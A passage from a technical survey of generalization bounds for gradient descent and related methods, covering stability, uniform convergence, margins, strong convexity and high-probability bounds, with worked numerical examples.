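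Most of this factor arises because momentum covers more distance with the same η. The gradients add up, so a step size of η acts like η/(1 − μ) without momentum. At equal effective step sizes and equal training losses, the bound on the distance at μ = 0.9 is about five times larger than without momentum after one pass, but only 1.3 times larger after 100 passes. The method can therefore keep the 1/n rate when F* is below 1/n, given at least about n/(1 − μ) steps.

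The two results are compatible because their settings differ. Attia and Koren's example uses full-batch gradients, momentum that approaches 1, and the worst pair of data sets. The positive result uses random draws, constant momentum, and an average over data sets. For Nesterov's version of SGD with changing momentum, the same paper proves an average stability bound that grows only polynomially in the number of steps.

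### Clipping and robust averaging

Some algorithms do not simply average the gradients of the training examples. Private training clips gradients, shortening any whose norm exceeds a fixed limit, so that no single example has too much influence. Robust training discards outliers. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation*, prove that in more than one dimension, the only rules that keep the step non-expansive for all smooth convex losses are weighted sums of the gradients with fixed non-negative weights, plus a fixed vector.

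Clipping gradients can move two gradient descent runs farther apart, even when the loss is smooth and convex. Let the loss be w₁²/2 + 3w₂, which is convex and 1-smooth, and clip gradients to norm 1. At (0, 0), clipping changes the gradient from (0, 3) to (0, 1). At (4, 10), it changes the gradient from (4, 3) to (0.8, 0.6). After one step with η = 1, the distance between the runs grows from 10.77 to 10.88, while without clipping it would fall to 10. The gradient at (4, 10) has a larger first component, so clipping scales it down more, and this run moves down less along w₂ although the slope in that direction is the same at both points.

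The proof generalizes this example. If changing one gradient moves the combined gradient in any other direction, there is a quadratic loss for which the step moves two runs farther apart. Boudou and colleagues also show that this added expansion increases the worst-case instability of many practical rules. They do not determine how large the increase is, so the theorem rules out the standard proof but does not show that these methods generalize badly.

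The problem with clipping can disappear in the realizable case. By the self-bounding inequality, an example with loss at most C²/(2β) has a gradient of norm at most C. Once every training loss is below this level, clipping at C leaves the gradients unchanged and the ordinary stability argument applies.

Restricting the losses also helps. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Its steps are non-expansive if every loss is a sum of smooth convex functions of single coordinates. Boudou and colleagues mention standard least squares as an example, but (⟨w, x⟩ − y)² has this form only if x has at most one non-zero coordinate.

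### Rounding

Computers store parameters with finite precision. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies updates rounded to multiples of a fixed grid spacing, for losses that are convex, smooth and Lipschitz.

Rounding GD to the nearest grid point raises the worst-case generalization gap from order T/n to order T/√n, treating η and the grid spacing as constants. The proof uses a single parameter w and the loss −zw, where z is 0 or 1, so the average gradient depends only on the fraction of ones in the training set. If this fraction is at a rounding threshold, replacing one training example changes every update by a full grid unit, and after T steps the two runs are T grid units apart. The uniform stability of rounded GD is therefore of order T for any n. But only about one training set in √n is that close to the threshold,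 so the gap is of order T/√n. The proof requires gradient steps larger than half a grid unit.

SGD with the same rounding is more stable, because most of its steps use an example that both runs share. In one dimension, rounding can't push the runs apart on these shared steps, and the stability bound remains of order T/n. In higher dimensions, a gradient step might shorten the difference between two runs from (1, 0) grid units to (0.5, 0.5), but rounding each coordinate might then lengthen it to (1, 1). This raises the worst-case bound to order T²/n for T up to n.

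Random rounding, which rounds up or down with probabilities that make the result correct on average, makes the gap depend on the dimension d. Even after one step, the gap can be of order √(η√d)/n. As with the trimmed mean, the steps are non-expansive on average if each loss is a sum of functions of single coordinates. These theorems assume exact gradients and parameters that always lie on the grid. Many low-precision training methods keep a high-precision copy of the parameters, so the results do not apply directly to them.

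### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, a gradient step on a smooth loss can push two runs apart. Smoothness still limits the difference between their gradients to β times the distance between their parameters, so each step multiplies that distance by at most 1 + βη. The loss −βw²/2 attains this factor. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance can grow by a factor of about 14,000 in 100 steps.

Hardt and colleagues obtained a useful bound for SGD by letting the step size decay as c/t at step t. A difference that appears at step t then grows by at most a factor of (T/t)^(βc) by step T, which is a power of T instead of an exponential. They also used the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example. Suppose that the losses lie between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing this example in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and in that case the losses differ by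 at most 1. Otherwise the difference starts later and has less time to grow. Adding the two cases gives

expected gap ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

Choosing the best t₀ gives a bound of order T^(βc/(1 + βc))/n. The next table shows its value for β = L = 1, n = 10,000 and ten passes (T = 100,000).

| c | Total of all step sizes | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.09 |
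| 10 | 121 | 5.1, vacuous |

The sum of the step sizes corresponds to the horizon ηT and grows only like c·log T, so the bound is informative only for short training horizons. In the convex realizable case, by contrast, the fast-rate guarantee allows a horizon of order n/β, here 10,000. The non-convex bound also controls only the gap between training and test loss, and SGD may never reach a low training loss.

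The same trick doesn't work for full-batch GD because GD uses the replaced example from the first step. For c = 1 and the same number of steps, the corresponding bound on its generalization gap is about 33, even though the losses never exceed 1.

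## Linear prediction: refined forms of uniform convergence

The stability argument covers every smooth convex loss, but it fails when the loss has kinks, and its bound grows with the length of training. Uniform convergence can avoid both problems if the loss depends on w only through a single linear score ⟨w, x⟩, as in least squares and logistic regression. It then holds in any dimension, and refined versions give fast rates.

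### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of predictors can fit random signs. Let ξ₁, …, ξₙ be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. The complexity of the ball ‖w‖ ≤ B is

Rₙ = E sup { |(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩| : ‖w‖ ≤ B },

for the worst possible inputs with ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ 1. The sum is the inner product of w with the vector v = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ, so its largest absolute value over the ball is B‖v‖. In the squared norm of v, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

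E‖v‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ 1/n.

Therefore Rₙ ≤ B/√n. The dimension never enters, because the random signs make the inputs largely cancel.

We bound the generalization gap by comparing the training set with a second independent sample. Exchanging the i-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so we can multiply each difference in loss by a random sign. The expected maximum of F(w) − F_S(w) over the ball is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the score, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the scores, which gives the bound 2LB/√n (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002).

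By contrast, the losses in the missing-coordinates problem can fit random signs. With 2ⁿ coordinates, there is a 63% chance that some coordinate is visible in exactly the examples with sign +1. The unit vector along this coordinate has loss 1 on those examples and 0 on the others, so the complexity of the losses stays above a constant for every n.

### A fast rate for every vector that fits the data

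Srebro and colleagues proved an optimistic form of uniform convergence for non-negative losses that are β-smooth in the score. Let b be the range of the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the ball satisfies

F(w) ≤ F_S(w) + K[√F_S(w) · (√β·Rₙ·log^1.5 n + √(b·log(1/δ)/n)) + β·Rₙ²·log³n + b·log(1/δ)/n],

where K is a constant below 10⁵. Without the constant, the logarithms and the terms that depend on δ, this is

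F(w) ≤ F_S(w) + Rₙ√(βF_S(w)) + βRₙ².

The theorem does not require convexity. Its proof considers only the w with training loss at most r. The self-bounding inequality bounds the average squared slope of their losses by 2βr, so the complexity of these losses is of order √(βr)·Rₙ, up to logarithms. This is as large as r only when r is at most of order βRₙ², which determines the size of the last term.

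For a w with zero training loss, only the terms of order 1/n remain, so the bound is of order βB²/n up to logarithms. This holds for every such w in the ball, not just for the output of one algorithm.

A simple case of least squares shows why. Let x be coordinate direction i with probability pᵢ, and let the labels be ⟨w*, x⟩ without noise, with ‖w*‖ ≤ B. A w with zero training loss agrees with w* on every coordinate in the training set. At most n/(2 log n) coordinates can have pᵢ ≥ 2 log n/n, and each of these is missing from the training set with probability at most 1/n². Almost certainly, then, every coordinate where w is wrong has pᵢ below 2 log n/n. Since w and w* are at most 2B apart, the risk of w is at most

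(2 log n/n)·(2B)² = 8B² log n/n,

or 0.0074·B² at n = 10,000.

The argument works because an input x of norm at most 1 can't have large components along many perpendicular directions. The average squared components of x along perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so at most 1/p directions can have an average of p or more. The theorem doesn't cover Feldman's losses because they depend on w through exponentially many inner products. A single example can penalize half of at least 2^(d/6) directions, so some direction can go unpenalized in all n examples and still have a high risk.

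The linear-regression case of the long-training conjecture also rests on this theorem. Since GD on a realizable problem stays within 2B of its starting point, its risk is of order B²/(ηT) + βB²/n, up to logarithmic factors, for every horizon. However, the constants are large. Later work by some of the same researchers puts the factor in front of βRₙ² at about 200,000·log³n. With βB² = 1, the bound drops below 1 only at about two billion examples, whereas the stability bound at a horizon of order n is already 0.0004 at 10,000 examples.

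### Early-stopped gradient descent and the choice of ball

If no w fits every example, GD may travel much further than B. In *Thinking Outside the Ball*, Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022) study this case for convex losses that are L-Lipschitz in the score but need not be smooth. Their version of GD has no projection or penalty and outputs the average iterate.

The obvious approach is to find a ball around the origin that always contains the output. Each step moves w by at most ηL, so a radius of ηLT is enough. For B = 1, the sum of the optimization error and the bound on the gap is then of order

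ηL² + 1/(ηT) + ηL²T/√n.

The best choice is ηT = n^(1/4)/L, which gives an error of order L/n^(1/4). At n = 10,000 and L = 1 this is 0.1, compared with 0.01 at the usual 1/√n rate.

Amir and colleagues use two one-parameter problems to show that this approach can't do better. In the first, which covers ηT larger than n^(1/4)/L, every example has the same loss, Lw. The true gap is therefore zero, but GD moves so far that the bound on the gap is at least of order L/n^(1/4). In the second, which covers smaller ηT, the loss is Lw/n^(1/4), which is so flat that GD's optimization error is also of order L/n^(1/4).

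The solution is to centre the ball on a point of the path v₁, v₂, … that GD would take on the population risk F from the same starting point. Computing this path requires knowing the distribution, but the path does not depend on the training set. Uniform convergence over a ball of radius K around any point vₜ bounds the gap by 2LK/√n, because shifting the centre only adds a term to the random sum in the Rademacher complexity that is the same for every predictor in the ball and averages to zero.

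It remains to show that GD on the training loss stays near this path. Let δ_t be the distance between w_t and v_t. Convexity of F_S gives

δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² + 2η‖∇F_S(v_t) − ∇F(v_t)‖·δ_t + 4η²L².

The two gradients are both evaluated at v_t. Since v_t does not depend on the training set, ∇F_S(v_t) is an average of n independent gradients with mean ∇F(v_t), and the difference is typically at most about L/√n in any dimension. After T steps the distance is of order

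ηLT/√n + ηL√T.

With T = n and η = 1/(L√n), this distance is of order 1, but GD may move up to √n from the origin. At n = 10,000, a ball around the origin must have radius 100, which gives a useless bound of 2L. A ball of radius 1 around the population path gives a bound of 0.02L.

GD therefore reaches the 1/√n rate after n steps, up to logarithms, whereas general convex losses with kinks can require n² steps. For n = 10,000, this reduces the number of single-example gradients from 10¹² to 10⁸. Stability can't explain the result at these settings, because it only bounds the distance between two runs to order 1, which is too weak to bound the generalization gap. The argument here only needs GD to stay within a distance of order 1 from a fixed path, because uniform convergence holds around that path.

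### Logistic regression on separable data

Recall that the logistic loss approaches zero along a unit vector u, without ever reaching it, if y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ > 0 on every example. The number γ is the margin, and inputs again satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The proofs compare GD with a point that has almost no loss. The vector

w_ε = (log(1/ε)/γ)·u

has a loss of at most ε on every example. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 lengthens this vector by only 6.9/γ.

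One line of research explained generalization here through the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on separable data, GD with the logistic loss converges in direction to the separator with the largest margin on the training set. Standard margin bounds then limit its error rate. But the convergence is logarithmic. Shamir (2020) points out in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* that it guarantees a positive margin on all training examples only after more than about exp(1/γ) steps, which for γ = 0.01 is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

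Shamir avoids this by asking only for a reasonable margin on most of the training examples. The proof is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of GD with very small steps, and for the exponential loss exp(−y⟨w, x⟩). When the training loss has fallen to ε, the norm of w is at most 2 log(1/ε)/γ, because gradient flow has not moved away from w_ε. At most a fraction p of the training examples can have a loss of ε/p or more. All the others have a score of at least log(p/ε) in the correct direction, and dividing by the norm shows that their margin is at least

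(γ/2)·log(p/ε)/log(1/ε).

With ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, for example, 99% of the training examples have a margin of at least γ/4. Since the training loss is at most 1/(γ²T) at time T, a margin bound then limits the error rate on new examples to order

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to logarithms. The bound holds for every T and does not grow with further training. It concerns only the fraction of misclassified examples, though, and a model can classify well while its logistic loss is high on the few examples it gets wrong.

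*Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* bounds the loss itself. The gradient norm of the logistic loss is at most the loss, which for small losses is much stronger than the square-root bound that smoothness provides. As in the earlier stability proof for GD, the replaced example adds at most η/n times two gradient norms to the distance between the runs at each step. In a simplified version of the argument, these norms are now at most the losses, so the average distance between the runs after T steps satisfies

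E‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖ ≤ (2η/n) Σ_t E[F_S(w_t)] ≤ (2/n)(‖w_ε‖² + 2ηTε).

The second inequality is the usual optimization bound for steps of at most 1/(2β), with w_ε in place of w*. The logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the gap is no larger than this distance. Choosing ε = 1/(ηT) gives

expected gap ≤ (2/n)(log²(ηT)/γ² + 2).

The bound depends on the horizon only through a logarithm. The next table adds the bound on the training loss, for γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000.

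| Horizon ηT | Bound on training loss | Bound on gap | Bound on population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.017 | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0004 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10⁸ | 0.000007 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so the first row also limits the expected error rate to about 12%.

Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, returned to the problem with uniform convergence. GD has a low training loss and stays within a distance of order log(T)/γ from the origin, and the theorem of Srebro and colleagues turns these two facts into a bound on the risk. For the logistic loss the rate is the same as the one from stability,

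log²(T)/(γ²T) + log²(T)/(γ²n),

but it holds with high probability, and the method extends to any smooth convex loss that decreases to zero. The price is the constant K, which makes the bound uninformative at n = 10,000. For someone who needs a number, stability is the better tool here.

Schliserman and Koren also prove nearly matching lower bounds, so the slow growth with T is real. This growth does not refute the long-training conjecture, which concerns problems where some w attains zero risk. How soon gradient descent overfits depends on how fast the loss decays for large scores s. The next table ignores constants and treats γ as one.

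| Decay of the loss | Risk after n steps | Value at n = 10,000 | Steps until the risk can reach a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−s) | log²n/n | 0.008 | exp(√n), about 10⁴³ |
| 1/s² | 1/√n | 0.01 | n², or 10⁸ |
| 1/s | n^(−1/3) | 0.05 | n^1.5, or 10⁶ |

For the slowly decaying losses, stability gives better rates than margins. With a 1/s² tail, stability guarantees an error rate of order 1/√n after n steps, while the margin of GD's limiting direction guarantees only n^(−1/3). With a 1/s tail, the margin guarantee is vacuous. Because these are upper bounds, the comparison suggests that early stopping helps with these losses but does not prove it.

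### When the likely outputs are already too many

The bounds so far shrink as n grows, because the norm of w grows more slowly than √n or because GD stays near a fixed path. For neural networks, such bounds may not shrink. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the distance from the initial weights grew at least like n^0.4. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), while two published bounds based on uniform convergence rose at least like n^0.68. (The bounds behaved better with larger batches.)

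Nagarajan and Kolter use a linear classifier to show that uniform convergence bounds can fail even when they cover only the parameters that the algorithm is likely to output.

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a short signal part, 2yu with ‖u‖ = 1/√n, and a noise part q. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The weights w start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase y⟨w, x⟩. The resulting weights are 2nu on the signal part and Σᵢ yᵢqᵢ on the noise part.

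On a new example, the signal part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The noise part contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which equals 1 when D = 1,024n. In that case, the classifier makes a mistake with probability about 0.00003. On a training example, the noise part also contains the example's own noise, which adds about 32 in the correct direction, so y times the score is about 36.

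Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, gives a new data set S′ that is exactly as likely as S, because the noise is symmetric. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′, because y times its score is about 4 − 32 = −28 on each one.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude some atypical training sets, as long as the remaining ones have probability at least, say, 3/4. Then S and S′ both remain with probability at least 1/2. The bound must therefore hold for the classifier trained on S when its error is measured on S′, where that error is 1 although its population error is almost zero. So the bound can't be much below 1, even if it considers only classifiers that the algorithm produces and that all predict well.

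The same happened in an experiment with a wide two-layer network that learned to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label produced an equally likely data set, and the trained network misclassified every point in it.

The linear example is consistent with the theorems for linear prediction. Its signal gets weaker as n grows, and the shortest w with ⟨w, x⟩ = y on every example has norm √n/2. Bounds of order βB²/n, whether from uniform convergence or stability, therefore don't shrink as n grows, so the fast rates don't explain why this classifier works.

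The argument also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute value of the gap between training error and population error. On S′, the training error is far higher than the population error, which is the harmless direction. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation but note that existing techniques essentially bound both sides. A one-sided bound over the likely outputs holds in their example, but only because those outputs all have low population error, which is what the bound was supposed to prove.

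### Surrogate predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can apply to a simpler predictor close to the learned one. For any such surrogate q,

F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) = [F(ŵ) − F(q)] + [F(q) − F_S(q)] + [F_S(q) − F_S(ŵ)].

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle term, over the possible surrogates. The other two terms need separate arguments.

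Their clearest example is a classifier for strings of 2d random bits that errs only on the complements of the training inputs, meaning the same strings with every bit reversed. Its risk is at most n·2^(−2d), but it misclassifies the entire complemented training set, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random ones. This leaves the population risk unchanged on average and lowers the error on the complemented set to about 2^(−k). For n = 10,000 and strings of 200 bits, replacing 30 bits gives a bound of 0.0002 on the expected gap.

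For linear regression with more parameters than examples, Negrea and colleagues study ŵ, the shortest w that fits all the noisy labels. Their surrogate q is the shortest w that would fit the labels without the noise. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under known conditions on the inputs, but bounding the effect of the noise, F(ŵ) − F(q), still requires the direct analysis by Bartlett and colleagues that had already solved the problem. After a correction to the paper, the final bound essentially matches that earlier result. Uniform convergence can therefore provide part of the bound, but it doesn't make the rest easier to prove.

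### Vectors that fit noisy labels exactly

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, keep the learned predictor and restrict the comparison to vectors with zero training loss. In their regression problem, the labels depend on a few signal features, plus noise of variance s². The inputs also include very many junk features, whose total variance λ grows more slowly than n. The junk parts of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a model can use them to absorb the label noise with hardly any effect on new predictions.

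GD from the origin converges to the shortest w with zero training loss, and the population risk of this w approaches s², the lowest possible. Its squared norm is about s²n/λ, and over a ball of that size the largest gap between training loss and population risk goes to infinity. Two-sided uniform convergence also fails over the likely outputs alone. If the signs of the junk features are reversed, a typical output has a training loss of 4s² on the reversed data set but a population risk of s², so the gap is 3s² in absolute value.

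Both failures involve vectors with a high training loss. The highest population risk approaches α²s² among vectors that fit the training labels exactly and are at most α times as long as the shortest such vector. One that is 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a risk of at most 1.21s² in the limit. Low norm and zero training loss together guarantee a low risk here, but neither is enough alone.

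The theorem of Srebro and colleagues has the right form for this problem but the wrong constant. For n = 10,000, λ = 100 and s = 1, the squared norm of w and the squared length of an input are both about 100. Their product divided by n is 1, the value of F*. Any constant factor above 1 would therefore give a bound above the best possible risk, however large n is.

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduced the factor from 200,000·log³n to 1 for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. Up to lower-order terms, every w in the ball satisfies

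F(w) ≤ (√F_S(w) + Rₙ)²,

where Rₙ is now the complexity for typical inputs instead of the worst ones. At zero training loss this is Rₙ², which approaches s² for the shortest solution. Since the bound also allows a positive training loss, it covers GD that stops before it fits the labels exactly, as well as regression with explicit penalties.

A constant of 1 would also explain the earlier example in which a model memorizes random labels without harm. In that example, the squared norm divided by n is exactly 1, equal to F*. But its inputs are coordinate directions, and Zhou and colleagues prove their result only for Gaussian data.

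### Which forms survive

Most of the refined forms depend on the linear score. In Feldman's smooth problem, the bad minimizer has zero training loss and norm 1, so restricting uniform convergence to vectors that fit the data does not help. Restricting it to a ball around the population path can also fail for general convex losses. GD stays near that path for every convex Lipschitz loss, but for the kinked losses on which it overfits, the ball contains bad solutions as well as good ones.

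| Form of uniform convergence | Loss of one linear score | General convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap over a fixed ball | Holds, order BL/√n | Fails once d is of order n |
| Zero training loss in a fixed ball, smooth loss | Holds, order βB²/n up to logarithms | Fails |
| Gap over a ball around the population path | Holds, order 1/√n for early-stopped GD | Can fail |
| Two-sided gap over the likely outputs | Can fail if the norm of w grows like √n | Can fail |
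| Zero training loss with leading constant 1 | Holds for Gaussian regression, even if the norm of w grows with n | Fails |

For smooth linear prediction, uniform convergence is thus an alternative to stability. It gives better guarantees for long training but much worse constants. For general smooth convex losses, proving the 1/n rate still requires analyzing the algorithm.

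## Strong convexity, and guarantees for a single training run

The dimension-free 1/n rates for gradient descent described so far depend on a small best risk F*. Curvature is another way to get such rates. If the training loss rises steeply enough in every direction away from its minimum, replacing one example can hardly move the minimum, even if the labels are noisy and the losses have kinks.

A function f is λ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a quadratic:

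f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (λ/2)‖v − w‖².

At a kink, a subgradient replaces the gradient. Smoothness means the curvature is at most β, and strong convexity means it is at least λ. The condition number β/λ determines how fast GD converges.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker. It requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum:

F_S(w) − min F_S ≤ ‖∇F_S(w)‖²/(2μ).

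A differentiable λ-strongly convex function satisfies the PL condition with μ = λ, but the condition requires neither convexity nor a unique minimizer. In least squares with more parameters than examples, the training loss is not strongly convex because it is flat along some directions. It still satisfies the condition, with μ equal to its smallest non-zero curvature.

High-dimensional least squares has little curvature even when n is large. Since inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 can't have large components along many perpendicular directions, λ is at most 2/d. A bound proportional to 1/λ can therefore grow with the dimension.

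### Why curvature makes the minimizer stable

Suppose that the losses are L-Lipschitz and that the training loss is λ-strongly convex for every training set. Let ŵ and ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the minimizers for two training sets S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ that differ only in example i. Each minimizer beats the other on its own training set by at least (λ/2)‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖². Adding the two inequalities cancels the shared examples and leaves

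λ‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖² ≤ (1/n)[f(ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) − f(ŵ, zᵢ) + f(ŵ, zᵢ′) − f(ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ′)] ≤ (2L/n)‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖.

The minimizers are therefore at most 2L/(λn) apart, and their losses on any example differ by at most 2L²/(λn). Since the optimization error is zero, the replacement identity gives

E[F(ŵ)] − F* ≤ 2L²/(λn).

This bound gives a 1/n rate for any F*, without requiring smoothness. For L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it equals 0.002. The bound is uninformative when λ is of order 1/n, so it is consistent with the weakly curved problems whose unique minimizer overfits.

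Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to each loss creates curvature where there was none. The penalty is the same for every example, so it cancels in the calculation above and the gap is still at most 2L²/(λn). But the penalty also pulls the minimizer away from w*, which costs up to λB²/2:

E[F(ŵ)] − F* ≤ λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn).

The two terms trade off as they do for early-stopped GD. The best choice is λ = 2L/(B√n), which gives the same slow rate, 2BL/√n. With B = L = 1 and n = 10,000, λ and the bound are both 0.02. Raising λ to 1 would lower the stability term to 0.0002 but raise the penalty's contribution to 0.5.

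### Gradient descent in about log n steps

GD only approximates the minimizer. If its training loss is Δ above the minimum, its output may be as far as √(2Δ/λ) from the minimizer, which can add up to L√(2Δ/λ) to the risk. Keeping this at order 1/n requires Δ to be of order 1/n². For smooth losses, Δ falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a multiple of log n steps is enough. For losses with kinks, the bound on Δ after T steps falls only like 1/T. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, therefore use order n² steps and leave open whether fewer would be enough.

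With smooth losses, the guarantee does not weaken as training gets longer. If two runs use training sets that differ in one example, a step of size η ≤ 1/β multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηλ, and the differing example adds at most 2ηL/n. These effects balance at a distance of 2L/(λn), so the runs never get further apart than that.

Nikolakakis and colleagues remove the Lipschitz assumption. They assume non-negative β-smooth losses and a λ-strongly convex training loss, but the loss on a single example need not even be convex. With step size 2/(β + λ) and

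T = ½(β/λ + 1) log n

steps, the expected excess risk is of order √(log n)/n for fixed β and λ. For β/λ = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 465 steps, or 4.65 million single-example gradients. SGD needs order n steps for a 1/n rate under similar curvature, so GD again saves sequential steps rather than computation. The distance from the starting point to the training minimizer and the minimum training loss must also stay bounded as n grows.

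### What an expected value says about one run

All these bounds are on the excess risk averaged over training sets. An algorithm with excess risk 0.2 in one run out of a hundred and zero in the others has an expected excess risk of 0.002, the value in the example above. As with one-pass SGD, Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average into one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but multiplies it by 1/δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound of 0.002 becomes 2,000.

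The problem gets worse when people train many models and keep the one with the lowest training error. Feldman and Vondrák give this case as a reason for wanting high-probability bounds. If the total failure probability for 100 models is to be 1%, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.0001. Markov's inequality then multiplies the bound by 10,000, whereas a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ would multiply it by about 9.

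Markov's inequality does not apply to the generalization gap, because the gap can be negative and large positive and negative values could cancel in the average. One-pass SGD has a direct proof of a high-probability bound in the realizable case, but bounds of this kind for full-batch methods and exact minimizers usually rely on uniform stability.

### Removing the extra factors

An ε-uniformly stable algorithm with losses between 0 and M has an expected gap of at most ε. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the first general high-probability bound on the gap in 2002. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2ε + M/n, so a standard inequality for functions of n independent examples limits its fluctuations to order √n(ε + M/n). The bound is useless at ε = 1/√n, which is the stability of many algorithms tuned for the slow rate.

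The stability term has since shrunk in four steps, the last in *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026). The next table gives the term's values for n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and M = 1, omitting constants. Every bound also contains a sampling term M√(log(1/δ)/n), which is 0.021 here.

| Bound | Stability term | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 | 0.021 |
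| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(Mε log(1/δ)) | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε log n · log(n/δ) | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | ε log n · log(1/δ) | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε log(1/δ) | 0.046 | 0.00046 |

At this n, a newer bound is not necessarily smaller. For ε = 1/√n, the 2020 bound is smaller than the 2018 bound only with more than about 700,000 examples.

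A sum of random signs shows why the factor √n was too large. Let U be the sum of n fair signs, and consider the quantity (ε/2)(U²/n − 1), which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use to test their main inequality. Flipping one sign changes this quantity by about 2ε|U|/n. The change is 2ε in the worst case, when |U| = n, but |U| is usually near √n, which makes the change only 2ε/√n. The quantity therefore fluctuates by order ε, rather than the ε√n that the worst-case change would suggest. It also reaches about ε log(1/δ) with a probability not far below δ, so the factor log(1/δ) cannot be removed.

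The remaining factor of log n was an artifact of the earlier proofs. The gap is an average of n terms, one for each example, up to an error of order ε. Each term averages to zero over its own example, and replacing any other example changes it by at most 2ε. Feldman and Vondrák and their successors split the data set recursively, and each of the roughly log₂ n levels added an error. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle all pairs of examples at once, which lowers the constant in the central inequality from about 238 to 15 at n = 10,000. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also construct a stable learning algorithm whose gap matches the new bound up to constants, so no general bound for uniformly stable algorithms can be of smaller order.

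The new bound is still large with its printed constants. Its stability term is 84ε log(e²/δ), which is 5.5 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. If ε = 1/√n, this term drops below 1 only when n is more than about 300,000 examples.

None of these bounds implies that the 1/n rate of GD on smooth realizable problems holds with high probability. The proof of that rate controls the distance between two runs only on average over data sets. At a horizon of n/β, the bound on uniform stability is 2L²/β, which does not shrink with n.

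### High-probability rates for strongly convex losses

The sampling term keeps the gap at order 1/√n. Even an algorithm that always outputs the same w, and so has ε = 0, has a gap of this size. The excess risk can be smaller because it compares the losses at ŵ and w* on the same examples, which cancels most of the sampling error.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy use strong convexity to quantify this. If w has excess risk r, then ‖w − w*‖² is at most 2r/λ. The difference f(w, z) − f(w*, z) is at most L‖w − w*‖ in size, so its variance is at most 2L²r/λ. Averaged over n examples, such differences fluctuate by about √(2L²r/(λn)). If the excess risk is no larger than this fluctuation, then

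r ≤ 2L²/(λn).

The full proof gives a bound of order L² log n · log(1/δ)/(λn) for the minimizer of the training loss, which answers a question from 2009 up to a factor of log n. Uniform convergence cannot replace stability here, as we saw in the penalized missing-coordinates problem.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove the log n here too. For L = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 from Markov's inequality, 0.042 from Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, and 0.0046 from the new result. The proven constant changes the comparison, however. The new bound is

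1310 L² log(e²/δ)/(λn),

while Markov's inequality gives 2L²/(λnδ), which is smaller unless δ is below about 1/7,000. The logarithm pays off for very small failure probabilities. Guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.01 with δ = 10⁻⁶ takes about 21 million examples with the new bound and 2 billion with Markov's inequality.

### Rates of 1/n²

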